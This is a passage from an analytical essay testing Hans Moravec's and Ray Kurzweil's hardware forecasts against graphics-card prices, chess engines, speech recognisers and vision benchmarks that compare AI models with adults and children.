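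The 16-bit date leaves more margin, but it depends on how the card stores its running totals. The 2018 card reaches 114 trillion operations per second when it keeps those totals in 16 bits too. With 32-bit totals, which lose less accuracy, the speed halves to about 57 trillion, according to the University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti*. The first card to pass the target with 32-bit totals and within the budget was the RTX 4090, which does 165 trillion and went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599.

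When the cards came out, it was doubtful whether 8-bit and 4-bit operations should count. *The NVIDIA Turing GPU Architecture Deep Dive* (Oh, 2018) says that only some neural networks tolerate such low precision. Developers now routinely run large models at 8 bits and often at 4 bits. Eight-bit operations also fit Moravec's sources fairly well, since digital cameras commonly record brightness in 8 bits and he allowed one byte (8 bits) for the state of a synapse. Four-bit operations are harder to defend as equivalent to his instructions.

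All these figures are peaks, and real programs fall short of them, often by half or more. At a third of peak speed, the 2018 card misses the target at both 16 and 8 bits, but the RTX 4090 still meets it, with about 110 trillion 16-bit operations per second when totals are also kept in 16 bits. So 2018 to 2022 is a reasonable range for when computers reached the target, and even 2022 is well before Moravec's deadline.

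The two forecasts printed in *Mind Children* were easier to meet, because their target was only 10 trillion operations a second. The supercomputer forecast allowed $10 million and set a deadline of 2010. In 2004, as Moravec recalled that year, Virginia Tech met it by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, with a measured speed of over 10 trillion operations a second. The 2018 graphics card meets the forecast for a personal computer even at 32-bit precision.

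### The 2026 price rise

Graphics cards have since become much more expensive. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported in late October that the RTX 5080 cost more than the RTX 5090 had at launch. *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (TechSpot, 2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months.

At $2,000, the RTX 5080 uses up the whole adjusted budget and provides 56 trillion 32-bit operations a second, a little over half the target. By a 32-bit standard, the forecast came true in early 2025 but no longer holds. At 16 bits, each $1,000 spent on this card buys about 113 trillion operations a second, roughly what $1,000 bought in September 2018. In the eight years since, the price of this computing power has fallen only when adjusted for inflation.

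Computers can still reach the target at 8 bits. The RTX 5050, the cheapest card of the current series, sold in the US from $420 in TechSpot's survey, 68 percent above its list price. It peaks at about 105 trillion 8-bit operations a second and leaves nearly $1,600 for the rest of the computer.

### Did computers double in power every year?

Moravec reported that the doubling time of computer power had fallen from two years to one. Going from 100 MIPS in 1997 to 100 million MIPS takes about 20 doublings. Home computers would have reached that power in 2017 with a doubling every year, or in 2027 with a doubling every 18 months, the pace he gave for the 1980s. His forecast of the 2020s therefore matches the slower pace and is about a decade later than yearly doubling implies.

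Moravec's forecast needed its slack, because personal computers fell well short of doubling in power every year. By 2008 he rated them as about a match for a 0.1-gram brain, in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. That is roughly 7,000 MIPS on his scale, whereas yearly doubling from 1997 would have given about 200,000.

Later measurements of graphics cards and AI chips also come out slower than one doubling a year:

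| What was measured | Period | Doubling time | Year in which 20 doublings from 1997 would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's assumption | late 1990s | 1 year | 2017 |
| Speed per dollar of 470 graphics cards | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 2046 |
| Speed per dollar of AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 2031 |

Both sets of measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For the earlier one, it compared the cards' speeds with their prices. For the newer one, it divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. By the newer measure, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Even at the top of that range, it would take 1.4 years to double. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then grew at close to Moravec's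 rate as a new generation of NVIDIA chips took over the market.

A line drawn from Moravec's 100-MIPS computer of 1997 to the 2018 graphics card shows a millionfold increase in 21 years, almost exactly one doubling a year. The line fits because it changes units, from processor instructions to 16-bit operations on tensor cores. On the 2018 card alone, switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor arithmetic gives a factor of eight, or three doublings. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, likewise treats tensor cores and new number formats as gains on top of the underlying trend.

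Gains from lower precision are real for anyone running a neural network, but each can happen only once, and there is little left to gain below 4 bits. They also exaggerate the improvement between generations of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* attributes much of the RTX 5090's advertised improvement to 4-bit arithmetic. Measured at 8 bits, the card is 27 percent faster than its predecessor. Epoch AI's newer figure avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's operations by the number of bits, so doubling the operations by halving the precision leaves the figure unchanged.

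Graphics cards surprised a Foresight Institute (2009) writer who used Moravec's numbers. The writer had expected a machine with Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second to cost $1,000 in about 2020, but two years later found cards with a couple of trillion selling for about $500. Fifty of them would have reached 100 trillion for $25,000, a price within reach of a hobbyist.

### Memory

At one megabyte per MIPS, the home computer Moravec forecast would have 100 terabytes of memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes and the RTX 5090 has 32, so even the RTX 5090 would need about 3,000 times as much memory to match it.

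Buying the rest would cost far more than the adjusted budget. Ordinary desktop memory cost about $3 a gigabyte in mid-2025, before the current shortage, so 100 terabytes would have cost $300,000. By early 2026 the price had passed $10 a gigabyte, raising the total to over $1 million, or 500 times the budget. Memory cost roughly $1 a megabyte in 1998, so even before the shortage its price had fallen only about 300-fold in 27 years. If the price fell at that rate again from its mid-2025 level, 100 terabytes would cost $2,000 in about 2050.

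Moravec explained the one-to-one ratio by saying that such a machine can read its whole memory in about a second, which suits work at human speed. The RTX 5090 moves 1,792 gigabytes a second, so it would need nearly a minute to read 100 terabytes, even if it had that much memory. Before the shortage, 100 terabytes of hard disks cost about $2,000, but reading five 20-terabyte disks would take most of a day.

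Moravec's ratio of MIPS to megabytes has held up fairly well on the machines that are slower than he forecast. A desktop computer with a 320,000 MIPS processor and 32 to 64 gigabytes of memory has 5 to 10 MIPS per megabyte. The RTX 5080 graphics card has about 14,000, counting 16-bit operations as instructions. Moravec had noticed that audio and video processors have far more MIPS per megabyte than ordinary computers, and graphics cards are much the same kind of machine.

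The memory shortfall does not change the date of hardware parity, but no home computer can store as much as Moravec thought a brain stores, and none will by 2030.

### Kurzweil's target

Kurzweil forecast that about $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. To get there from the 500 MIPS that Moravec gave for AI programs in 1998, computer power would have had to double about every ten months. The best consumer graphics card within the inflation-adjusted budget in 2020 was the RTX 3090, at $1,499. It performed 142 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 285 trillion at 8 bits, which fell short of the forecast by factors of about 140 and 70.

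An RTX 5080 at its October 2026 price is still about 90 times too slow for Kurzweil's forecast at 16 bits and 22 times too slow at 4 bits. The computing power he forecast will be available for $2,000 between 2034 and 2042, depending on the number of bits and which of Epoch AI's two growth rates continues. His hardware forecast of 2020 was therefore at least 14 years too early, but nearly all of the error comes from his estimate of the brain's computing power, which was higher than Moravec's. With Moravec's estimate, 2020 would have been about right.

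### Computers carried by robots

Moravec's forecasts were ultimately about robots, which have to carry much of their computing with them. In 2004, Moravec wrote that Seegrid was building vehicles that steered by sight, using onboard computers that performed about a billion operations a second. By his estimate, that matches the processing rate of one human retina.

The current equivalent is Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. NVIDIA says Boston Dynamics, 1X and Amazon Robotics are among the companies building on it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available* reported that the developer kit cost $3,499 when it went on sale in 2025. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* now lists it at $5,499.

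The same page advertises 2,070 trillion "sparse" 4-bit operations a second, a count that includes multiplications by zero, which the chip skips. Leaving those out halves the figure, and moving from 4 to 8 bits halves it again, to about 520 trillion. That is five times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain and about 500,000 times his estimate for the retina. At 32 bits, Thor's 2,560 general-purpose cores perform only about 8 trillion operations a second, which is 8,000 times his retina estimate and less than a tenth of his brain estimate.

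The retina comparison depends a lot on which retina estimate is used. The neural network fitted to salamander cells implies about 10^13 FLOP/s for a human retina. By that estimate, Thor could run about 50 retinas at 8-bit precision, but not quite one at 32-bit precision.

A robot builder can therefore buy a computer that reaches Moravec's target of 100 trillion operations a second and draws at most 130 watts, but it costs more than twice the price he had in mind. Cheaper modules are due in early 2027. The smallest, the T2000, does 400 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If NVIDIA counts these the same way as Thor's, they are equivalent to 100 trillion 8-bit operations, which would exactly meet the target.

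Memory is the tighter limit here too. Thor has 128 gigabytes and the T2000 will have 16, while Moravec's figure was 100 terabytes, nearly 800 times Thor's. The mid-sized T3000 will have less than half of Thor's peak speed, yet NVIDIA expects it to run language and robot-control models about as fast. Thor and the T3000 both move data in and out of memory at 273 gigabytes a second, so most of Thor's arithmetic capacity probably sits idle much of the time while it waits for data on these models.

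## How much computing did world-class chess need?

An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the work of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. A program released in 2016 appears to reach Kasparov's rating at around 100 MIPS, the speed of a 1997 home computer. Moravec had used Deep Blue's victory to support his estimate of the brain's computing power, and the gap between 3 million and 100 MIPS badly weakens his argument.

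### The 1/30 argument

A chess program like Deep Blue chooses a move by looking ahead through its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and picks the move that does best against good defence. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Moravec multiplied the two and got 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, which is 1/30 of the figure for the whole brain that he had estimated from the retina. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so he took Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue as support for that estimate.

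The instructions needed per position and the positions searched per second are both rough figures. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, estimated that the chips he had designed did the work of up to 40,000 instructions per position. At 200 million positions a second, the upper limit makes Deep Blue equivalent to 8 million MIPS, or 1/12 of the brain. His conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, imply a range of 10,000 to 40,000 instructions. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million positions a second in the match's longer searches, with speeds near 200 million typical only of quieter positions. The lowest of these figures give 1.3 million MIPS, or 1/80 of the brain, so Moravec's result is well inside the range.

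A worse problem is that Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's computing power by his own brain estimate, so the match could not independently confirm that estimate. Dividing by the 10^13 estimate in *Mind Children* gives an efficiency of about 1/3, and dividing by Carlsmith's 10^15 gives about 1/300, neither of which is obviously less plausible than 1/30.

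The brain can be far less efficient than any of these. In the same paper, Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of his figure for the brain. He therefore accepted that people do arithmetic with almost none of their brain's power, and he had no theory for why the fraction for chess should be near 1/30 rather than much lower.

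The fraction also depends on the opponent. Hsu thought that just one of Deep Blue's 480 chips played at the level of a strong grandmaster. At 2.5 million positions a second and Moravec's 16,000 instructions per position, one chip is equivalent to 40,000 MIPS, or 1/2,500 of the brain's computing power. Moravec did say that hardly anyone but Kasparov could manage 1/30. But a strong grandmaster's brain is no smaller than Kasparov's, so the gap between 1/30 and 1/2,500 reflects differences in chess talent more than the computing power of brains.

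At most, the match could have set a lower limit on how much computing Kasparov's brain does. If his brain does less computing than every program that can play as well as he does, it must be using a better method than any of them. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS would be that limit only if no program could play as well with less.

### Search and chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Deep Blue's designers did not think that speed alone had won the match. The 1996 version had 216 chips, searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but Campbell and colleagues considered the search already good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the part that scores a position. They expanded it from about 6,400 features, such as king safety, to more than 8,000. Hsu wrote that further software work could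 have made the machine two to four times faster, but that the team chose to improve its chess knowledge instead.

A hardware bug early in 1997 provided a rough test of that choice. It slowed a single chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, so the chip searched about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. The extra knowledge evidently helped, but the chip also did more calculation on each position than the commercial programs could, so it used more computing power than they did.

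Deep Blue also relied on older ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If the program tries moves in the best order, it can search about twice as deep for the same work. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu calculated that pruning at this scale reduced the work by a factor of up to 40 billion. Moravec credited the progress of computer chess from 1956 to 1997 to "a handful of good ideas" and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences that machines could explore. Pruning was one of those good ideas, and by Hsu's calculation its saving was up to 4,000 times as large as that increase.

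### Newer programs on older computers

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Equally rated players are expected to score half the points each, while a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about three quarters. Kasparov's rating before the match was about 2815 according to Hsu, and 2850 or 2860 according to other sources.

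Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how slow a computer could be and still play world-class chess. The test used Stockfish 8, a free chess engine released in 2016 that contains no neural network. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of itself and a series of older engines, then used published benchmarks to convert the results into MIPS. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850 at 68 MIPS, slightly below the 70 MIPS of an Intel 486 processor from 1994.

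A year later Hippke redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of MIPS ratings. These are some of the results:

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

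A modern engine reaches Kasparov's level by examining around 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 20 to 40 billion in the three minutes it had for each move, several hundred thousand times as many. This was partly because its designers insisted on following every line of play to a minimum depth to guard against simple mistakes, whereas modern engines stop following most lines early.

Hippke moved the date of the necessary home computer from 1994 to 1997. The later date looks cautious, because the published speeds suggest an earlier year. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that the ratings assume. That is enough for a rating of nearly 2980. By Moravec's figures, personal computers provided 30 MIPS in 1995 and just over 100 in 1997, so the two studies roughly agree.

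These figures are approximate. Hippke warned of errors of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000, and had to recompile the program for the oldest processors. In the first experiment, Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory, which Hippke admitted was almost unheard of on a 486, although according to a later post, memory size makes little difference to the rating. The ratings come from games between engines, and Stockfish has never played a world champion on a 1995 computer. Even if the true requirement were ten times higher, about 1,000 MIPS, it would still be thousands of times less than Deep Blue's computing power.

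Moravec's argument gives absurd results if world-class chess needs 100 MIPS rather than 3 million. If the brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS, Kasparov used it for chess with an efficiency of one in a million. If his efficiency was 1/30, his whole brain had only 3,000 MIPS, three times Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. The lower limit that chess sets on the brain's computing power has fallen to about 100 MIPS, far below all the forecasters' estimates.

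### How much came from hardware?

Hippke also ran the comparison in the other direction, giving an old program more computing power. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster in that time, which raised the old program's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions in a rating list of many engines, and 30 percent of the 631-point gap in games between Stockfish versions. Hippke concluded that hardware accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better programs for the rest. Counting doublings of computing power gives a similar split, with three from faster hardware and the equivalent of five from better programs. The test used only fast games, and the shares could differ at slower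 speeds.

The two contributions are also hard to separate in principle, because programmers use fast computers to find better programs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Each test takes many games. A 1994 computer could probably have run something close to Stockfish 8, but nobody in 1994 had the computing power to develop it this way. This supports Moravec's reply to McCarthy that slow machines hold up research.

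### Chess without search

Some neural networks now play well without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained a network with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to predict those estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

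Later networks do better with less. The ratings below all use the scale on which the 270-million-parameter network has 2299:

| Network | Parameters | Rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and Chalmers, small network, 2024 | 6 million | 2105 | 0.2 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 2024 | 270 million | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Monroe and colleagues, 2026, choosing a move directly | 191 million | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
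| Monroe and colleagues, 2026, scoring every legal move | 191 million | 2466 | 152 billion |

The small network comes from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024). Both of their teams designed the network around the geometry of the board, so that, for example, a rook's square connects easily to the squares the rook can reach. In two years this work cut the operations per move more than fiftyfold, with a small gain in strength. At the speed Moravec estimated for the human brain, 7.6 billion operations would take 76 microseconds.

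These networks are not as strong as Kasparov was, and their exact level is uncertain. The network rated 2299 against other programs reached 2895 against people on the website Lichess in blitz, where games last a few minutes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that the evidence does not justify calling such networks "grandmaster", since online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings and nobody has tested such a network at classical time controls. Training their own network through self-play without search raised its score on a large set of chess puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, but made it at best slightly stronger in games.

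The networks also depend on a great deal of search done before they play, to produce their training data. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days on one processor to label the positions for Ruoss and colleagues. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network learned from 500 million games of about 200 positions each, in which an earlier network had evaluated about 600 positions per move. That comes to some 60 trillion evaluations made in advance, which let the finished network choose a move with only one.

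Search during play still adds more than any of these improvements. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network has a rating of 1,658 when it picks moves without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

### General language models

Language models not trained specially for chess play much worse. Ruoss and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1755 against other programs on Lichess. The benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and rated OpenAI's o3 at 758 on its low reasoning setting. Chessdom reported that o3 had won an exhibition tournament among general models in August 2025. Newer models play better. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of its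 chess ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Their makers have since replaced all of these models, so the best general models of late 2026 probably play better than these ratings suggest.

Training accounts for most of the difference in how well language models play chess. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630. A language model can also play well with a chess network attached, but the strength then comes from the chess network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, in which a language model takes the output of a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero as input. Queen is rated 2697, and the chess network alone is rated 2987. The language model alone is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

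A general language model can do many things, and its total computing is roughly known, so it allows a comparison Moravec could not make. Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. Such a model uses about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion in all, to write each word or part of a word, and a chess move usually takes more than one of these. The 6-million-parameter chess network plays 350 points better than GPT-3.5 with 0.2 billion operations per move. GPT-3.5 therefore applied its computing to chess with an efficiency of about 1/1,000 at best. A brain may be more or less efficient, but Moravec's guess of 1/30 was generous for a system that spends most of its capacity on other things.

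## How much computing do machine vision and speech recognition need?

Moravec based his estimate on vision, the field he worked in, and used chess only to support it. Vision and speech are also easier to check task by task, because he recorded how many MIPS particular tasks took in the 1990s. Transcribing clear speech as accurately as an ordinary human transcriber now takes between 1,500 and 15,000 MIPS, hundreds or thousands of times less than his brain estimate implies for hearing. Labelling photographs takes about 10,000 MIPS. But leading AI models of 2026 still fail visual tasks that people find easy, so how much computing human-level sight needs depends on which visual tasks are included.

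### The vision ladder

In his 1998 paper, Moravec listed what computers of increasing speed could do with images. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line or spot, at 10 it could follow a patch of grey shades, and at 100 it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 to find three-dimensional objects in clutter.

The lower three figures describe machines that already worked, such as smart bombs at 10 MIPS and Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles at 100 MIPS. The top figure is extrapolated from programs that took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. An hour at that speed is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would execute in 3.6 seconds. A robot with that computer could therefore search a bin of parts once every few seconds, far less often than a person glances at one.

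The table compares these figures with those for later methods. Every row uses ten images a second, Moravec's rate for the retina, except the last, which uses one image every 3.6 seconds.

| Task | Moravec's figure (MIPS) | Later method | Operations per second (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track a line | 1 | Search 20 rows of pixels | 0.6 | Met |
| Follow a grey patch | 10 | MOSSE tracker, 2010 | 9 | Met |
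| Follow a road | 100 | PilotNet, 2016 | 540 | Met by Navlab; the newer system uses five times as much |
| Coarse 3D awareness | 1,000 | Simple stereo matching | 120 | Beaten |
| Find objects in clutter | 10,000 | YOLO11n, 2024 | 1,800 | Beaten in two dimensions, missed in three |

Tracking a line takes very little computation. A program that checks 20 rows of 320 pixels, at ten instructions per pixel, executes 64,000 instructions per image. To track a grey patch, a program has to find the part of the new image that best matches the patch from the last one. The MOSSE tracker does this with three Fourier transforms, a mathematical shortcut for comparing the patch with every position at once. For a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the whole step takes about 850,000 operations.

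NVIDIA's PilotNet steers a car along a road using one camera. It has 27 million connections, each requiring a multiplication and an addition, so it performs 54 million operations per image. PilotNet learned to steer from recordings of human drivers, so its designers did not have to program in what a lane marking looks like. Moravec had foreseen this change from hand-programming to learning. He wrote that programmers crafted the best 1-MIPS programs by hand, but that programs at 100 MIPS weighed so many possibilities that a learning program could adjust them better than an overburdened programmer.

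Stereo matching estimates distance from how far each point shifts between two cameras. Testing 32 possible shifts for each point of a 320-by-240 image, at five instructions per test, takes about 12 million instructions per pair of images. A 1,000 MIPS computer could do this with plenty of capacity left to build a rough map. Estimating detailed depth from a single camera takes far more computing. The smallest version of Depth Anything V2, a network from 2024, has about 25 million parameters and applies most of them to each of 1,369 patches of the image. This takes close to 70 billion operations per image, or 700,000 MIPS at ten images a second.

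YOLO11n draws boxes around 80 kinds of everyday object and needs about 6.5 billion operations per image, less than a fifth of Moravec's 36 billion, but its boxes are flat and he described a three-dimensional task. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), the best of six general AI models scored 17.3 out of 100 at placing boxes around objects in three dimensions, and a specialised vision system scored 16.8. Bin-picking in a factory is easier than this test because the robot usually knows which part it is looking for and can use a depth camera. Locating arbitrary objects in three dimensions from ordinary photographs is still inaccurate, even on computers far faster than 10,000 MIPS.

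The ladder is therefore fairly accurate for the tasks Moravec had in mind, but it stops at 10,000 MIPS because researchers in the 1990s could not run anything much more elaborate. His figure for the human brain is 10,000 times higher and rests on the retina estimate alone.

### Speech since Sphinx II

Moravec's example for speech was Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. It could transcribe continuous speech from arbitrary English speakers, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. Its word detectors learned from hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

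Modern recognisers have no fixed vocabulary, because they assemble words from smaller pieces. Researchers usually score them by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) ÷ words spoken

The error rates below are for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. It has one test set of clear recordings and another of harder ones.

| Transcriber | Parameters | Operations per second of audio | Errors, clear | Errors, harder |
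|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny, English (OpenAI, 2022) | 39 million | 1.5 billion | about 6% | about 15% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI, 2023) | 1.55 billion | 80 billion | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Parakeet 0.6B v2 (NVIDIA, 2025) | 600 million | 15 billion | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Canary-Qwen (NVIDIA, 2025) | 2.5 billion | about 75 billion | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Paid human transcribers (2015) | | | 5.8% | 12.7% |

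The operation counts are estimates from each network's design. Parakeet, for example, condenses the sound into 12.5 steps per second and uses each of its 600 million parameters about once per step, with two operations per parameter. That makes 15 billion operations per second of audio, or 15,000 MIPS, about 130 times what Sphinx II had. Canary-Qwen uses about five times as much computing as Parakeet and makes only slightly fewer mistakes.

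Whisper tiny needs about 1,500 MIPS, only 13 times as much as Sphinx II, to roughly match the human transcribers on clear recordings. By Moravec's ratings of personal computers, a home computer could have run it in real time by about 2004, so the hardware was available long before the program, as it was for chess.

Computers of the 1990s could not have trained such a program. NVIDIA trained Parakeet on about 120,000 hours of speech. Training on a second of audio takes roughly three times as many operations as transcribing it, so a single pass through the recordings takes about 2 × 10^19 operations. The computer that ran Sphinx II would have needed more than 5,000 years for that pass. Even one of Moravec's factory supercomputers, 1,000 times as powerful, would have needed more than five years.

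The human scores are easy to beat partly because the people who produced them were not especially careful. Baidu got its human figures for LibriSpeech from paid online workers. In 2016 Microsoft measured an error rate of 11.3 percent for professional transcribers on telephone calls between friends and relatives. A few months later IBM used a more careful procedure and measured 6.8 percent. A recogniser with an error rate of 9 percent would therefore beat people by Microsoft's measurement but not by IBM's.

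Conversation is also much harder to transcribe than text read aloud. Parakeet gets about one word in nine wrong on recordings of meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit at varying distances from the microphone. So although 15,000 MIPS is enough to transcribe audiobooks better than people can, it isn't yet enough to follow everyone in a noisy room.

### What the brain estimate implies for sight and hearing

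The retina estimate also gives a figure for part of the brain, at Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron.

Moravec estimated that the visual cortex has about 10 billion neurons, which would need 10^13 instructions per second, or 10 million MIPS. The retina adds only 1,000 MIPS.

Estimates of the share of the human cortex that mainly handles sound range from about 3 to 8 percent. If the same share applies to the whole brain, and the whole brain runs at 100 million MIPS, the low end gives 3 million MIPS for hearing. Parakeet transcribes speech with 1/200 of that, and Whisper tiny with 1/2,000. Both gaps are ten times larger if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate.

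One explanation is that transcription is a small part of hearing. People also work out where a sound comes from, recognise voices, notice sarcasm and pick out one speaker at a party. The retina estimate may also be too high, or the brain may do the same work less efficiently than a well-trained network. The speech results alone can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a forecaster who assumed that accurate transcription required as much computing power as the auditory cortex would have predicted it much too late. A factor of 200 delays the predicted date by about eight years if computing power doubles every year, and by nearly nineteen years at the slower rate that Epoch AI measured for graphics cards.

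### Why labelling images is narrower than sight

Labelling a picture takes even less computing relative to the brain estimate. The classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the estimate for the visual cortex, and is about as accurate as the usual human baseline. That baseline comes mainly from one computer scientist, Andrej Karpathy, who practised sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into its 1,000 categories. He left the right answer out of his five guesses for 5.1 percent of the images. A Microsoft system cut the error to 3.6 percent in 2015.

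ImageNet's categories include 120 breeds of dog, which most people with excellent eyesight could not name, so the test rewards knowledge that ordinary vision does not require. A classifier also has to give only one name per picture, so it can succeed without working out how far away the dog is, which way it is running, or whether the leg behind the fence belongs to it. Someone crossing a street needs that kind of information constantly.

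Rasheed and colleagues found a similar split in models far more capable than these classifiers. The models interpreted pictures well but were much worse at measuring or reproducing them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, beat a specialised system at drawing boxes around objects, but its errors in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions were 2.3 times those of a specialised system. When the researchers had it brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley with the help of an image generator, four pins became five and more pins appeared in an empty lane. The result looked plausible, and a label such as "bowling alley" would have fitted both versions.

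### Models against adults and children

The same study collected human scores from the papers that introduced each test. The table shows some of the comparisons, with scores out of 100. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six models on all of them.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
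| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Identifying tissue and cell types under a microscope | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The researchers favoured tests that leading models had not yet mastered, so these scores somewhat understate how well machine vision works in everyday use. The human scores also come from different groups of people. But the choice of tests alone does not easily explain why Astra is furthest ahead of people on mathematics problems posed in pictures and well behind them on counting and recognition, which need much less reasoning.

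*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested how well 1,667 adults and 19 models could tell real portraits from AI-generated ones. No model beat the average for adults in their twenties and thirties in June 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both did in July. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

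*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes visual problems such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other, counting separate fields in an aerial photograph, and finding every fabric patch with the same outline as a template. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent of the problems and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent.

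Zhang and colleagues chose pictures that a short description cannot capture. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise spatial relations. A person looks at such a picture repeatedly, following a rope a little way and then checking where it goes next. Most models convert the image into a fixed set of numbers once and reason from those, and they often guess where a path ends without following it. A count that is off by one scores zero, but the same rule applied to people. The test has only 85 problems, and newer models may do better, but neither limitation could plausibly explain a gap of 85 points.

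AI models also do much worse than adults on visual puzzles of the kind made for children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions based on the types of puzzle found in textbooks and development tests for children under 12. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent, while the best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent. On counting the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones, no model scored above 20.5 percent, and the adults made no mistakes.

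Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) took a shorter, 20-question version of the test. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and 20 questions are too few for precise scores. *KidVis* (2026), a separate test of basic visual abilities, has an even smaller baseline of three children aged six and seven, who averaged about 95 out of 100.

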